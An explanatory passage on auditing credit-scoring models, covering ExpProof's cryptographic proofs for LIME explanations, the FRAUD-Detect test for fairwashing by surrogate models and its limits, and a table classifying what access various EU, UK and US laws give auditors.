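1. The bank commits to its model's weights before it receives any applications. The general design of the model is public.
2. The applicant submits her details, along with a random number.
3. The bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.
4. Her software checks the proof.

The explanations come from LIME, a widely used method that creates artificial applicants similar to the real one, records the model's decisions on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to those decisions. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. Because the artificial applicants are random, a bank could rerun the method until religion no longer appeared in the explanation, as in the cherry-picking that Hinns and colleagues describe. To prevent this, ExpProof generates the artificial applicants by combining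 a random number that the bank committed to earlier with one from the real applicant, so the bank can't choose a convenient sample.

Producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes for standard LIME, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. Producing a proof took nearly five minutes for a version of LIME that first searches for the nearest applicant with a different decision. These figures are for very small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, on a server with 64 processors. Converting the networks to a form the cryptography can handle reduced their accuracy by about 1%.

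This would assure the applicant that the letter uses a fixed method to describe the committed model's output, which she couldn't confirm no matter how carefully she read the letter. She also wouldn't need to find other applicants to compare herself with.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the model is fair or the explanation method faithful. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could commit to a model trained to make biased decisions and produce harmless-looking explanations, like the manipulated models that Anders and colleagues built. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, LIME reported only the five largest weights, so a bank whose model gave religion the sixth largest could leave religion out of the explanation and still supply a valid proof. A bank could also use soft manipulation to choose the model before committing to it.

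Yadav and colleagues suggest that the bank also prove it trained the model as it claims. Chou and colleagues caution that such proofs show only that a training run could have produced the model. The bank still supplies the data and can select data that produces the result it wants.

### Explanations that fit one group better than another

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for one kind of fairwashing, in which a bank explains its model by publishing a simpler substitute. The auditor needs the decisions that a group of complainants received, their data (including the protected attribute), and the substitute's decisions on the same people. The auditor does not need the model or query access to it.

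The test compares how closely the substitute matches the original in each group. In the earlier bank example, the published rule matched the model on 98% of decisions and differed only by approving 20 more of the 100 applicants of religion A. It therefore matched on 80% of decisions for religion A and 100% for religion B, and every error was an approval where the model had rejected the applicant. A substitute not designed to deceive would more often make similar errors in both groups.

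The test, called FRAUD-Detect, calculates for each group how often the substitute approves people the original approved and how often it approves people the original refused. It then measures how much these rates differ between the groups, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Some reduction in the gap occurs even without any intent to deceive. Suppose the substitute approves a share T of the people the original approved and a share F of those it refused, with the same T and F in both groups. If the original approves a share p of a group, the substitute approves

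pT + (1 − p)F = F + p(T − F).

The gap in the substitute is therefore the original gap multiplied by T − F. If T is 0.9 and F is 0.1, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that fairwashing can't be avoided completely when the original model is unfair. But they call any reduction in the gap fairwashing, and an accidental reduction like this is deceptive only if the bank chose the substitute because of it.

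The researchers report that the measure differed by more than 0.6 between some honest and fairwashed substitutes. They also tested the case where a company knows about the detector and tries to evade it, and found that the company could produce only substitutes with gaps above 10 percentage points. This limits the deception but may not prevent it. If the original gap were 25 points, a substitute with a gap of 11 would still conceal more than half of it.

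Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that the company can still evade detection. The auditor's evidence consists of the company's own decisions, so the company knows exactly what she will compare. It can shrink the gap by making the substitute less accurate for everyone, so that she finds no difference in accuracy between groups. With a T of 0.7 and an F of 0.3, the 20-point gap would fall to 8 points, but the substitute would match only 70% of the decisions, and a low match is itself suspicious.

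False alarms are possible too. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2020 study by Begley and others that found lower-quality explanations for demographic minorities. A substitute built honestly may fit a small group worse because it had fewer examples to learn from. A difference in fidelity is therefore a reason to investigate the bank, not proof that it lied.

### Who has this access in law

Chou and colleagues also examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings, to find out what companies must disclose. They used a language model to search for the rules, then read and classified the results themselves. The table shows their classification of the rules for credit scoring.

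| Rule | Usual access | Further access on request or in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15, 22 and 58 | Documents | The model and its training data |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Documents | The model and its training data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Documents | None listed |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Documents | None listed |
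| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, section 80 | Documents | The model and its training data |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Documents | None listed |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act, rules on key factors | Documents | None listed |

By this classification, the right to an explanation in Article 86 and the two sets of US rules provide only the weakest kind of access. An auditor who has only documents can't detect either kind of manipulation that Chou and colleagues studied, or tell whether the applicant's letter left out her religion.

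The classification combines access for auditors, regulators, courts, affected individuals and the public in one column, so it doesn't show what the applicant could obtain herself. The GDPR entry, for example, merges Article 15, which gives people access to information about themselves, with Article 58, which sets out regulators' powers. A regulator's power to inspect a model wouldn't entitle the applicant to see it. The classification also doesn't show when each rule takes effect or how far a bank can rely on trade secrets to refuse a request. Anyone bringing a case would need to check the legal texts and court decisions for both.

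Other fields sometimes provide more access. Chou and colleagues list an Idaho law on bail and sentencing tools that guarantees access to the model and its training data. In several US criminal cases about DNA analysis software, the parties had access to the source code, while in others they had only documents. Source code can matter a great deal to a defendant, but it wouldn't show how many other models the developer tried first.

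Chou and colleagues found no setting where the rules require pre-registration, though some researchers do it voluntarily. A regulator with the model, the data and the code could therefore discover that a bank had edited its model to refuse someone, but might not be able to tell if the bank had instead chosen a model for that purpose.
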